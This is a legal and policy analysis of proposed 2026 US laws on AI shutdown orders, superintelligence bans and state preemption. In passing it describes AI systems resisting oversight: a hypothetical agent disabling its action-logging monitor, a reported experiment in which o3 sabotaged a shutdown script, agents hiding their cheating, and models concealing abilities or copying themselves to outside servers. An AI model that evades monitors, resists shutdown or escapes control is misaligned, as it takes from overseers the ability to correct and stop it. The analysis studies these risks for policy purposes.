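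The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which may be broader than the sponsors intended. A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so read literally, the definition covers almost any catastrophic risk. A court would probably require more urgency, given the section's title and the size of the power it grants, but "a catastrophic risk that could cause harm before ordinary enforcement could prevent it" would be clearer.

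The Senate draft is harder to assess because its sponsors had not published a text. According to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, a Reuters report from September 11, 2026, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were aiming to let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. They had not settled how much power the government would have. The scope was also uncertain. Cruz referred to "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which would cover a model that evades control only if it threatened one of those harms. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by September 29.

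Anthropic had already influenced those talks. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to...*, which relays reporting by Punchbowl News, says the company objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power of injunction. In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* says the draft would let the government stop a model "only with a judge's approval". The Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

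That is narrower than the framework Anthropic proposed in June, which would have let governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A model with a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster within two years poses a significant risk, but probably not an imminent one.

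#### Fines smaller than the revenue at stake

A model that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day. Its operator would forgo more revenue by obeying a shutdown order than it would pay in fines for defying one, whether the daily maximum was $20 million under the AI Kill Switch Act or $10 million for a single violation under the FRONTIER Act. The break-even point for the larger fine is

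365 × $20 million = $7.3 billion a year.

The FRONTIER Act's prison terms would deter executives more than its fines would. The AI Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalty, but the Secretary can ask the Attorney General to seek a court order. A company that ignored the order would be in contempt. Anthropic's June framework proposed fines tied to a company's global revenue, so that they would grow with its incentive to break the rules.

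### From detection to stop

Suppose agents built on a widely used model order medicines for 200 hospitals. On day 0, an engineer at the developer discovers that, in ordinary use, the agents have been switching off the program that records their actions. Nobody has been hurt.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the developer could stop the agents within minutes, because the bill requires it to have a shutdown switch. But the bill does not require the developer to use the switch without an order. If the company hesitates, it has 15 days to report the incident, which clearly qualifies for reporting because the agents concealed their actions from a monitor. The Secretary must then consult two other officials, with no deadline. If the company reports on day 15 and the consultation takes three days, the order arrives on day 18. The order could require the developer to move the hospitals to an earlier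 version of the model, which would be much safer than cutting them off.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the report would arrive by day 3 if the company accepts that it has lost control. The delay would then come from the finding, because officials would have to show that evading a monitor created an imminent catastrophic risk. Evasion alone is not enough. They could probably show this for agents that control medicines, and could serve an order on day 4 if they gave no notice. If the same agents behaved identically while tidying spreadsheets, the government might never be able to act. A company could also use the notice period to promise a repair, and the bill does not limit how long officials may wait for it.

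Going through an auditor would usually be slower. The FRONTIER Act gives a licensed assessor up to 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, and Anthropic's draft sets the same limit for evaluators. In both cases, the period starts only when the assessor or evaluator reaches a conclusion. CNA reported that under Anthropic's draft the period starts at the end of the assessment, which could take weeks.

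Under that draft, the Commerce Department must also persuade a judge. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that officials could not shut down a model themselves, even if they had determined the risk was imminent. Under ordinary federal court rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day of the request, sometimes without hearing the other side, and the order can last 14 days. If Anthropic's bill keeps those rules and the evidence is ready, going to court might delay a shutdown by a day or two. The delay would be weeks if the judge wanted experts to testify first.

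The power being negotiated in the Senate might not apply, because it is reportedly a power to block a model's release, and the hospitals already have the model. If the negotiators extended it to models in use, they would also have to decide whether an order to stop a model stays in force while a company challenges it.

The court therefore adds less delay than it seems to. The reporting deadlines in the two House bills differ by 12 days, which is longer than a judge would need to issue a temporary order. The agents may also have been switching off their monitor for months before day 0.

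### Hearings before or after the stop

In an emergency, the US government can stop a product before its owner has had a hearing without violating due process. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the government halt dangerous mining and hear the operator afterwards. The law required officials to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and the Court relied on the availability of prompt review.

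The AI Kill Switch Act seems to copy this arrangement. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary does not answer, the request counts as refused, so the company might never learn the reasons. The company is better protected by its right to petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. It could file on the first day and ask for a stay.

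The more serious gap is that the order has no expiry date and the bill provides no procedure for asking the Secretary to lift it. If the company repairs the fault in the tenth week, both periods for a challenge have already passed. The FRONTIER Act handles this much better. Each order must state the conditions for ending it. The Secretary must rescind the order once the developer meets those conditions, and must answer an application for rescission within 14 days.

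The FRONTIER Act is weaker on early court review. No court could review a provisional order until a final order follows, except on certain constitutional claims. If the provisional order lapses on day 45 without a final order, the company may never get a ruling on whether the halt was lawful. At $27 million a day, it would have lost about $1.2 billion in revenue by then. The Commerce Department hearing offers some protection, since the Secretary must produce the evidence and bears the burden of proof, but the Secretary also chooses the hearing officer.

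The amount of proof required for a shutdown should depend on the size of the feared harm. If lost revenue is a fair measure of the cost, a ten-day halt of the same model costs $274 million. To justify that cost, the halt would have to reduce the probability of a $1 billion disaster by at least 27 percentage points, or that of a $100 billion disaster by 0.3 percentage points. A single standard such as "material risk" covers both cases only if officials and judges read it flexibly.

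### Political abuse

Companies have a recent reason to fear this kind of power. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on national security grounds, according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported that the government lifted the restrictions on June 30 and access returned the next day. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. The Pentagon had banned it in February, and it had sued in March after being labelled a national security threat. This does not prove that the June order was retaliation, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in a law that requires a judge's involvement in such orders.

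The AI Kill Switch Act has the weakest protection against abuse. Its definition of loss of control is so broad that most large providers would probably have a qualifying incident every week. An official could use one as a pretext for an order, although the response would still have to be proportionate. An emergency order can also suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the system's terms of service. A Secretary could use this power to cut off a hostile newspaper's access to the system. Limiting suspensions to users connected to the incident would prevent this with little downside.

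The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons and notice to Congress within three days. The Act would also be the only authority under which any federal official, including the president, could limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule might not have prevented the June order, because the government gave a different reason for it. Anthropic would have had to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the government's real reason.

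Two other features of the bill would trouble a company that suspected retaliation. The Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones, so an official could threaten an unpublished 45-day halt to get concessions. The exception for constitutional claims covers only claims that the section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the bill, is unconstitutional. A company that accused the Secretary of punishing its speech would be challenging a particular order, so it might have to wait.

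Anthropic's draft offers the strongest protection against abuse, because an official with a grudge would need evidence that convinces a judge. It also reportedly bars every other agency from suspending a model. However, the government could not act on its own authority if the danger were only hours away. Congress could get most of the benefits of both speed and judicial review by letting the Commerce Secretary stop a model immediately for up to seven days and requiring a judge's approval to extend the suspension. A false alarm would then cost the developer at most a week of revenue, unless a judge agreed with the government.

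### Weights that nobody can recall

A company can shut down a model on its own servers, but not copies that other people have downloaded. The AI Kill Switch Act does not directly address downloaded copies. A developer that only publishes weights may fall outside the bill, since a download is arguably not a "hosted service" and free models earn no revenue. If a covered company both sells access to a model and publishes its weights, the duty to be able to "shut down such technology" could apply to every copy in the world. No company could comply with that, so the bill would in effect ban open release by the largest providers. The duty could instead apply only to copies the company runs, but that would leave most of the danger in place. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 avoided this ambiguity by limiting its shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, and Lieu and Moran could add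 the same limit to their bill.

The FRONTIER Act would work well before a model's release, because an order could forbid the release. After release, an order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the original's outputs, so the developer could not avoid it by making small changes and continuing under a new name. The order would not bind an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights, because that person is not acting together with the developer.

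A model that has copied itself to an outside server creates the same problem. The emergency order can suspend a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use", which does not cover an escaped copy. The bill does not clearly let the Secretary order the developer to help find the copy or to notify the server's owner. The AI Kill Switch Act is more flexible because it allows any proportionate action. It also requires a company under an order to preserve the model's weights and activity records, which investigators would need to recognise copies and trace where they went.

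### Systems that resist

Supporters of a shutdown duty have to explain how it would work on the systems that worry them most, those that try to avoid being switched off. In a 2025 experiment, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave AI models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs even when told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. This suggests that the models were resolving a conflict between instructions and had no stable goal of surviving. Still, the model could edit the script, so a shutdown mechanism of this kind depends on the model's obedience.

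A shutdown switch works better when the company operates it from accounts and machines that the model cannot reach. From there, the company can cancel the model's computing jobs, revoke its passwords or cut the power. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the ability to shut down but does not require the switch to be independent of the model or tested. The department could add both requirements by rule. For example, it might require a drill every three months in which staff shut down a running copy of the model while another copy, with all the access the model normally has, tries to prevent it.

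Even an independent switch is useful only if officials know when to use it. FindLaw asked how they would learn about a system that had become good at concealing its abilities. The AI Kill Switch Act treats such concealment as grounds for an order, but if the concealment succeeds, the Secretary has no incident to act on. The switch also becomes less useful as more work depends on the model. If a single model ran payroll, deliveries and hospital records for thousands of companies, an official might hesitate for days before stopping it. A capable system could therefore make itself harder to stop by being widely used.

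## Bans on superintelligent and self-improving systems

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, is the strictest of the federal proposals. It would forbid companies from building a sufficiently capable system, on the assumption that nobody could carry out an order to shut it down. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives the bill's numbers as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

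### What the bill bans and what it pauses

The permanent ban covers artificial superintelligence, hypothetical AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, nobody could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute such a system. Crowell & Moring describes a ban only on release, which would be much weaker because a system could escape during training. The sponsors' summaries support the broader reading.

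Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify the system's own functions.

The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI. Landes puts the threshold at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the figure in S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act. If a 10^26-operation run costs roughly $140 million, as estimated, a 10^25-operation run costs about $14 million. The pause would therefore affect many more companies than the handful in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Casar said the pause would not stop all AI systems, and he hoped AI would lead to medical breakthroughs.

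The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had established safety rules and a review process. The sponsors' summaries mention no deadline. A president who wanted the pause to end quickly could have the department write weak rules. President Trump might do so. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the United Nations "We will only encourage superintelligence", although he seems to use the word for AI in general. If he never nominated a secretary, the pause could instead last for years. Congress could reduce both risks by putting a deadline and minimum requirements for the rules in the statute.

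After the pause, a developer would have to submit its plans before starting work on an advanced system and obtain final approval before deploying it. This bill would let officials object much earlier than S. 5616, which tied its review to release. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but a system as capable as the sponsors fear might already have copied itself to computers the department cannot reach. The ban would therefore have to work mainly by deterring people from building one.

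Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and cancellation of the company's charter. Tom's Guide adds that the government could seize intellectual property and other assets, and that the prison terms would apply to people who break the law recklessly. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. An engineer would probably not face prison if a model became far more capable than anyone had reason to expect, but an executive who ignored warnings about a model's capabilities might.

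### Two definitions of superintelligence

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence in September. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By September 23, a system had to exceed human performance across "most domains", according to their announcement (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). A model that matched people in 70 of 100 domains and exceeded them in the other 30 would meet only the earlier definition.

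Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its general ability. For example, a specialised system that could design and release an unstoppable pandemic might qualify.

The summaries do not specify which humans a model would be compared with. A model might outperform the average adult in most academic subjects but not the best specialist in each. The choice of comparison group could determine whether the ban covers products already on sale.

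Section 3(5) of S. 2938, by contrast, covers only systems that meet all three of its criteria: they can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human performance across most domains, and potentially modify themselves in ways that could circumvent human control and endanger humanity.

The definition also covers AI that "can easily be modified" to have all three traits. This prevents a developer from avoiding the definition by, for example, adding a one-hour time limit that is easy to remove.

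S. 2938 uses this definition only to study superintelligence and propose ways to manage it, so vague wording does little harm. A criminal ban needs more precision, because constitutional due process requires criminal laws to give fair notice of what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because it was too unclear how much risk made a crime "violent". A defendant could similarly argue that a ban leaves unclear how much ability makes a model superintelligent.

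### A model that speeds up AI research

If a system must meet every criterion on a list, each added criterion shrinks the class of systems covered. If one criterion is enough, each addition enlarges it. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of meeting each of three criteria, independently of the others. Then

chance of meeting all three = 0.3^3 = 2.7 percent,

chance of meeting at least one = 1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66 percent.

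With six criteria, the figures are about 0.07 percent and 88 percent. The gap would be smaller in practice because capable models tend to gain several of these abilities together.

Anthropic reported that its Claude model led 26 percent of the company's internal research and development tasks by August 2026, a figure that National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* also cites. People still supervised the work. The table compares such a model with S. 2938 and three of the Sanders-Casar criteria that Crowell & Moring lists.

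| Bill | Criterion | Does the research model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Long autonomous work towards broad objectives | Arguably |
| S. 2938 | Human-level or better performance across most domains | Disputed |
| S. 2938 | Potential to modify itself and circumvent control | Arguably; it helps to build its successor, under supervision |
| Sanders-Casar | Acceleration of AI research and development | Yes |
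| Sanders-Casar | Unauthorised access to secured systems | Yes, if it can do what Claude models did in the 2026 breaches |
| Sanders-Casar | Continued operation despite a shutdown attempt | Uncertain; other models have sabotaged shutdown in experiments |

The model probably falls outside S. 2938, because a model must meet every criterion to be covered. If meeting a single Sanders-Casar criterion were enough to trigger the ban, the model would be illegal as soon as the ban took effect.

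Published accounts of the Sanders-Casar bill conflict on this point. Crowell & Moring presents the criteria as part of the definition of superintelligence, while Roll Call describes a separate list of precursors and joins its examples with "or", which suggests that one may suffice. Casar described the research criterion more narrowly, as AI's capacity to develop new AI "instead of humans", wording that would exclude a model that only helps human researchers work faster.

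The shutdown criterion, as Crowell & Moring paraphrases it, covers a system able to "continue operating even if a human tries to shut it down". Read literally, this could include an ordinary cloud service that keeps running on other machines after a technician switches one off, or a hospital system that correctly rejects an intruder's shutdown command. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids the second problem by referring to a lawful instruction to shut down.

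Congress could avoid choosing between "all of" and "any of" by treating the criteria differently. Demonstrated resistance to a lawful shutdown might be enough for a ban by itself, while speeding up AI research might count only if the system could also work for long periods without supervision. This would exempt ordinary coding assistants but still cover a system close to building its own successor.

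### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Recursive self-improvement means an AI system builds a better one, which then builds a better one still. Representative Ro Khanna, who cosponsors the Sanders-Casar bill, announced in late September that he would introduce a separate bill on it. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes at least a temporary ban on AI that improves itself and modifies its objectives without human input. The ban would last until the federal government had adequate safeguards. A new agency would write and enforce safety rules, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report directly to the agency.

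Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would impose criminal penalties on developers for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the bill would also create an offence of "crimes against humanity" for deploying AI models that destroy civilian populations. On November 18 the firm still described the bill as one Khanna planned to introduce, and he had apparently not done so by December 1. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed's framework would also ban recursive self-improvement and superintelligence.

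Khanna said that companies could not yet build the kind of system he wanted to prohibit, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. That makes his ban easier to accept, since it would not remove any existing product. But the condition "without human input" might be easy to evade. A company could have a model design, train and test its successor, then have one employee click "approve" and claim that this counted as human input. A better test would be whether people understood the changes and had enough time to reject them.

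### The case for a ban

The sponsors make their case mostly in speeches and press releases. It comes down to four premises:

1. Companies may soon build systems that exceed people at most cognitive work, perhaps by having AI design its successors.
2. Nobody knows how to keep such a system under control.
3. Losing control of one could cause permanent harm on a global scale.
4. Voluntary promises and weaker rules would probably not prevent this.

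Experts disagree most about the first premise. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, told the Harvard Gazette in *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) that many leaders of AI laboratories believe they are close to self-improving systems. Others think today's models mostly match patterns in earlier work and cannot make the conceptual leaps that improvement requires. Zittrain distrusts anyone with a firm timetable. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, goes further, calling superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

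The sponsors rely heavily on the breach of Hugging Face for their second premise. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. This is good evidence that current safeguards fail, but it does not show that better ones are impossible. Self-improvement would make the problem harder, because small faults could accumulate. If each generation had a 95 percent chance of preserving the last one's safeguards, they would have about a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of surviving 20 generations. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark also wrote that full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control, according to Isidore's *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself* (2026). They wanted the industry to be able to slow or pause,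 which is a much weaker remedy than a permanent ban.

The third premise does not require certainty of catastrophe. Someone who gave each of the first three premises a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the chance of disaster at 12.5 percent. Sanders made a similar point, saying he would rather be called an alarmist than be asleep at the wheel. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a ban has downsides too. They argue that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, and they prefer policies that help society withstand many kinds of failure.

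On the fourth premise, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Casar argued that no other industry sets its own rules according to how much risk it is willing to take. These points justify binding rules, but those rules could be licences or mandatory tests instead of a ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

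The premises also support a conditional ban better than a permanent one, because people may eventually learn to control these systems. In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported building it. Sanders quoted that call in an earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). His new bill has no such conditions, so lifting the ban would take another act of Congress.

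### Measuring a system before it exists

Critics can object that nobody can tell in advance whether a training run will produce superintelligence. The sponsors' practical answer is to combine a pause with a review. Officials can estimate before a run starts how much computation it will use, and the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle.

One way to do this would be to require tests during training as well as before and after it. If a run grew from 10^25 to 10^27 operations, testing the model each time the total doubled would take about seven tests. The developer could stop training if the model showed a prohibited ability. These tests would miss abilities that a model hid, or that appeared only when someone later gave it better tools, but they would still catch some dangerous systems before training ended.

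Existing models pose a more immediate problem, since some of them probably have precursor characteristics. The bill partly addresses this by having the department supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might be able to repair a model instead of destroying it. But developers often train a model to refuse a request without removing the underlying knowledge. Some dangerous abilities also cannot be separated from useful ones. A model speeds up AI research largely because it is good at writing and correcting code, so removing that ability would ruin it as a programming tool.

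### Rivals abroad

A unilateral ban could let China or another country take the lead. President Trump argued in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the AI Department work with the State Department on such agreements and would make export controls part of the effort to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

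Khanna replied that China does not want to lose control of AI either, and that it has more to fear because its political system is closed. He proposed a joint working group of American and Chinese technologists, leading to a treaty that both sides could verify and enforce.

The disagreement depends largely on whether the winner of a race to superintelligence could control it. If nobody could, finishing first would not benefit any country, and China would have its own reason to stop. If control is merely difficult, the more cautious country might be the one that stops. Even then, a unilateral ban could delay superintelligence. If the United States were a year ahead and stopped while China continued at the same pace, superintelligence would arrive a year later, but in China. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the world does with the year and how much more dangerous a Chinese system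 would be than an American one.

Verification would be hard at the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations. A thousand chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, could reach it in less than ten months, and inspectors could easily overlook a site that small. A treaty could set a higher limit that only very large data centres could reach, though the parties would have to lower it as training methods improved.

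## Federal override of state AI laws

The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials new powers over frontier models and, in section 9, take some powers away from the states. In 2025 Republican leaders twice tried to override state AI laws without offering federal safety rules in return, and failed both times. In 2026 Representative Obernolte and others began negotiating a trade in which Democrats would get federal duties on frontier developers, including duties about loss of control, in exchange for limits on the states.

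### Preemption with nothing in return

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz turned the provision into a condition on federal money. According to Butler (2025), *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, the Senate version would have stripped funding from states that enforced AI rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, moved to delete the provision, and on July 1 the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for deletion once the provision was sure to lose. Butler writes that by September Cruz was calling the idea "not at all dead".

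California did not enact its frontier safety law, Senate Bill 53, until September 2025. The House version of the moratorium would have let the state pass SB 53 but not enforce it until 2035, while Cruz's version would have let the state enforce the law if it gave up federal broadband money. Neither version would have required developers to report a loss of control.

President Trump pressed for another attempt at preemption in November 2025, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). Supporters tried to attach preemption to the defence act for fiscal year 2026, but that also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The final act contained no preemption clause. The effect on frontier safety laws would have depended on the clause's wording,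 which never came to a vote.

Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the Attorney General to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the portion of federal broadband money not needed to build networks.

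An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot void a state statute, so SB 53 took effect as planned on January 1, 2026. To stop it, the task force would have to persuade a court that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with federal law. The constitutional argument became harder after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though most producers were in other states. The conflict argument was weak because Congress had passed no frontier AI law.

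In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that treats laws like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if it did, the proposed statement would be hard to apply to a state duty to report loss of control, because no federal scheme covered such reports.

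Political pressure seems to have achieved more than litigation. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. In Utah, a frontier safety bill proposed by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House told a state Senate leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). HB 286 had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

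The White House published its own legislative framework on March 20, 2026. The framework asks Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). It would spare general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, along with zoning laws and rules on a state's own use of AI. It does not exempt frontier safety laws, and the objection to Utah's bill suggests that the administration would consider a law like SB 53 an undue burden.

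Lennett's list of the framework's key elements includes child safety, energy costs, scams and digital replicas of people's voices, but not loss of control. The framework recommends using existing agencies and industry-led standards, and recommends against creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly. If Congress had enacted the framework on those terms, states could have lost their power to require reports of escaped models without any federal agency gaining it.

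Six Democratic senators led by Brian Schatz responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would stop the executive order from taking effect, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026). Its House sponsors include Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, who have also sponsored federal proposals on advanced AI. Legislators can therefore support federal rules for frontier models without supporting an override of state laws.

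### The exchange

Jung, who works at the think tank TechFreedom, argued in June 2026 that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise. Republicans held only 53 Senate seats, so under the 60-vote rule an ordinary bill would need Democratic votes, and its sponsors would have to offer something Democrats wanted. The 2025 moratorium failed even though it was part of a budget bill that needed only a simple majority.

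Some Republicans proposed combining preemption with protections for children. House leaders hoped to add preemption to a package of online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Blackburn, who had led the vote against the moratorium, drafted the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which combines preemption with several new protections, including a duty on developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. An escaped model might cause such harm, but it could also harm people who have never used it.

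In its June blueprint, OpenAI proposed a trade on frontier safety that it called "reverse federalism". Congress would copy the common parts of frontier safety laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law, then stop states from regulating the same risks. Khan points out in her commentary that Congress would have to define "the same frontier safety risks" precisely or leave the courts to do it.

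The Great American AI Act draft appeared two days after the blueprint. It offered Democrats published safety plans and outside audits, and Republicans a freeze on some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) presents adding the audits and shortening the freeze from ten years to three as an attempt to make the trade politically workable. Two technology trade groups supported the draft, according to Hendrix, but Lieu and the other co-chairs of House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

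### What each clause would displace

The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while letting states regulate their use and deployment. Representative Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* notes that the text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would leave state frontier laws in place, which is hard to reconcile with the sponsor's description.

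The draft's line between development and deployment would have been hard to apply to loss of control. SB 53 requires a report of a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, which is more likely after release. California could therefore have argued that its reporting duty concerned deployment and fell outside the freeze. That argument would have been much harder to make for a model that escaped from an internal test and hurt someone. The draft might therefore have kept the state duty for released models but removed it for unreleased ones, which developers have had less time to study.

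#### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

The July bill covers fewer subjects than the draft but has no expiry date. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. Incident reporting expressly includes loss of control over a deployed model. It also includes other events in development or training that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm, so it probably covers a model's escape before release.

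The bill does not define "new". If it means "enacted after this act", SB 53 would remain in force and the bill would override only later state laws. If it means "beyond what this act requires", a state could keep a duty identical to the federal one. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so the sponsors did not intend the first reading, but a court would start with the text. The bill could use the clearer wording of Congress's 1976 law on medical devices, which overrides state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

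A more serious problem is that section 9(b) covers more developers than the federal duties do. A company must report a loss of control to the Under Secretary only if its model took more than 10^26 operations to train, but section 9 defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations escaped its developer's control, federal law would not require a report, and states apparently could not require one either. A judge might read the clause more narrowly because of its heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting", but replacing "AI model" with "frontier model" would remove the doubt.

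This gap would probably grow as training becomes more efficient, because the Under Secretary can only raise the federal threshold. Each increase would release some developers from federal duties without giving states back the power to regulate them.

States would keep some authority under the FRONTIER Act. Shutdown is not on the bill's list of covered subjects, so a state could apparently still require developers to maintain a way to turn off their models, which the bill itself does not require. SB 53's whistleblower protections should also survive, because section 9 covers disclosures by developers, not by their employees. A person injured by an escaped model could still sue its developer for negligence, since the bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers. The bill's immunity for licensed auditors would block a negligence claim against them, because it also applies to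 state law.

#### The other proposals

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September would also have overridden state AI laws. No text was public, so the extent of the override is unknown. If the final duties covered only the biological and nuclear threats that Cruz mentioned, but the override covered all frontier safety laws, California would lose its rule on loss of control with no federal replacement. Anthropic circulated its own draft but did not publish it, so that draft's wording on state law is also unavailable.

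S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, has no preemption clause. States could keep their reporting requirements and add others, and a court would set aside a requirement only if it conflicted with the federal programme. A state law that made developers publish the Energy Department's classified test results would clearly conflict.

| Proposal | State law it would displace | Time limit | Effect on state reporting of loss of control |
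|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium, House version | Enforcement of most AI laws | 10 years | No enforcement |
| Great American AI Act draft | Laws specifically regulating model development | 3 years | None during development; arguable after deployment |
| FRONTIER Act | "New" duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | None | No state duty, unless "new" spares existing laws |
| Trahan's November revisions | Laws weaker than the federal rule | No bill text | More protective duties survive |
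| Senate negotiators' draft | State AI laws, to an unknown extent | Not public | Unknown |
| Anthropic's draft | Text not public | Text not public | Unknown |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Open-records laws, for nonpublic information from companies | None | State duties survive |
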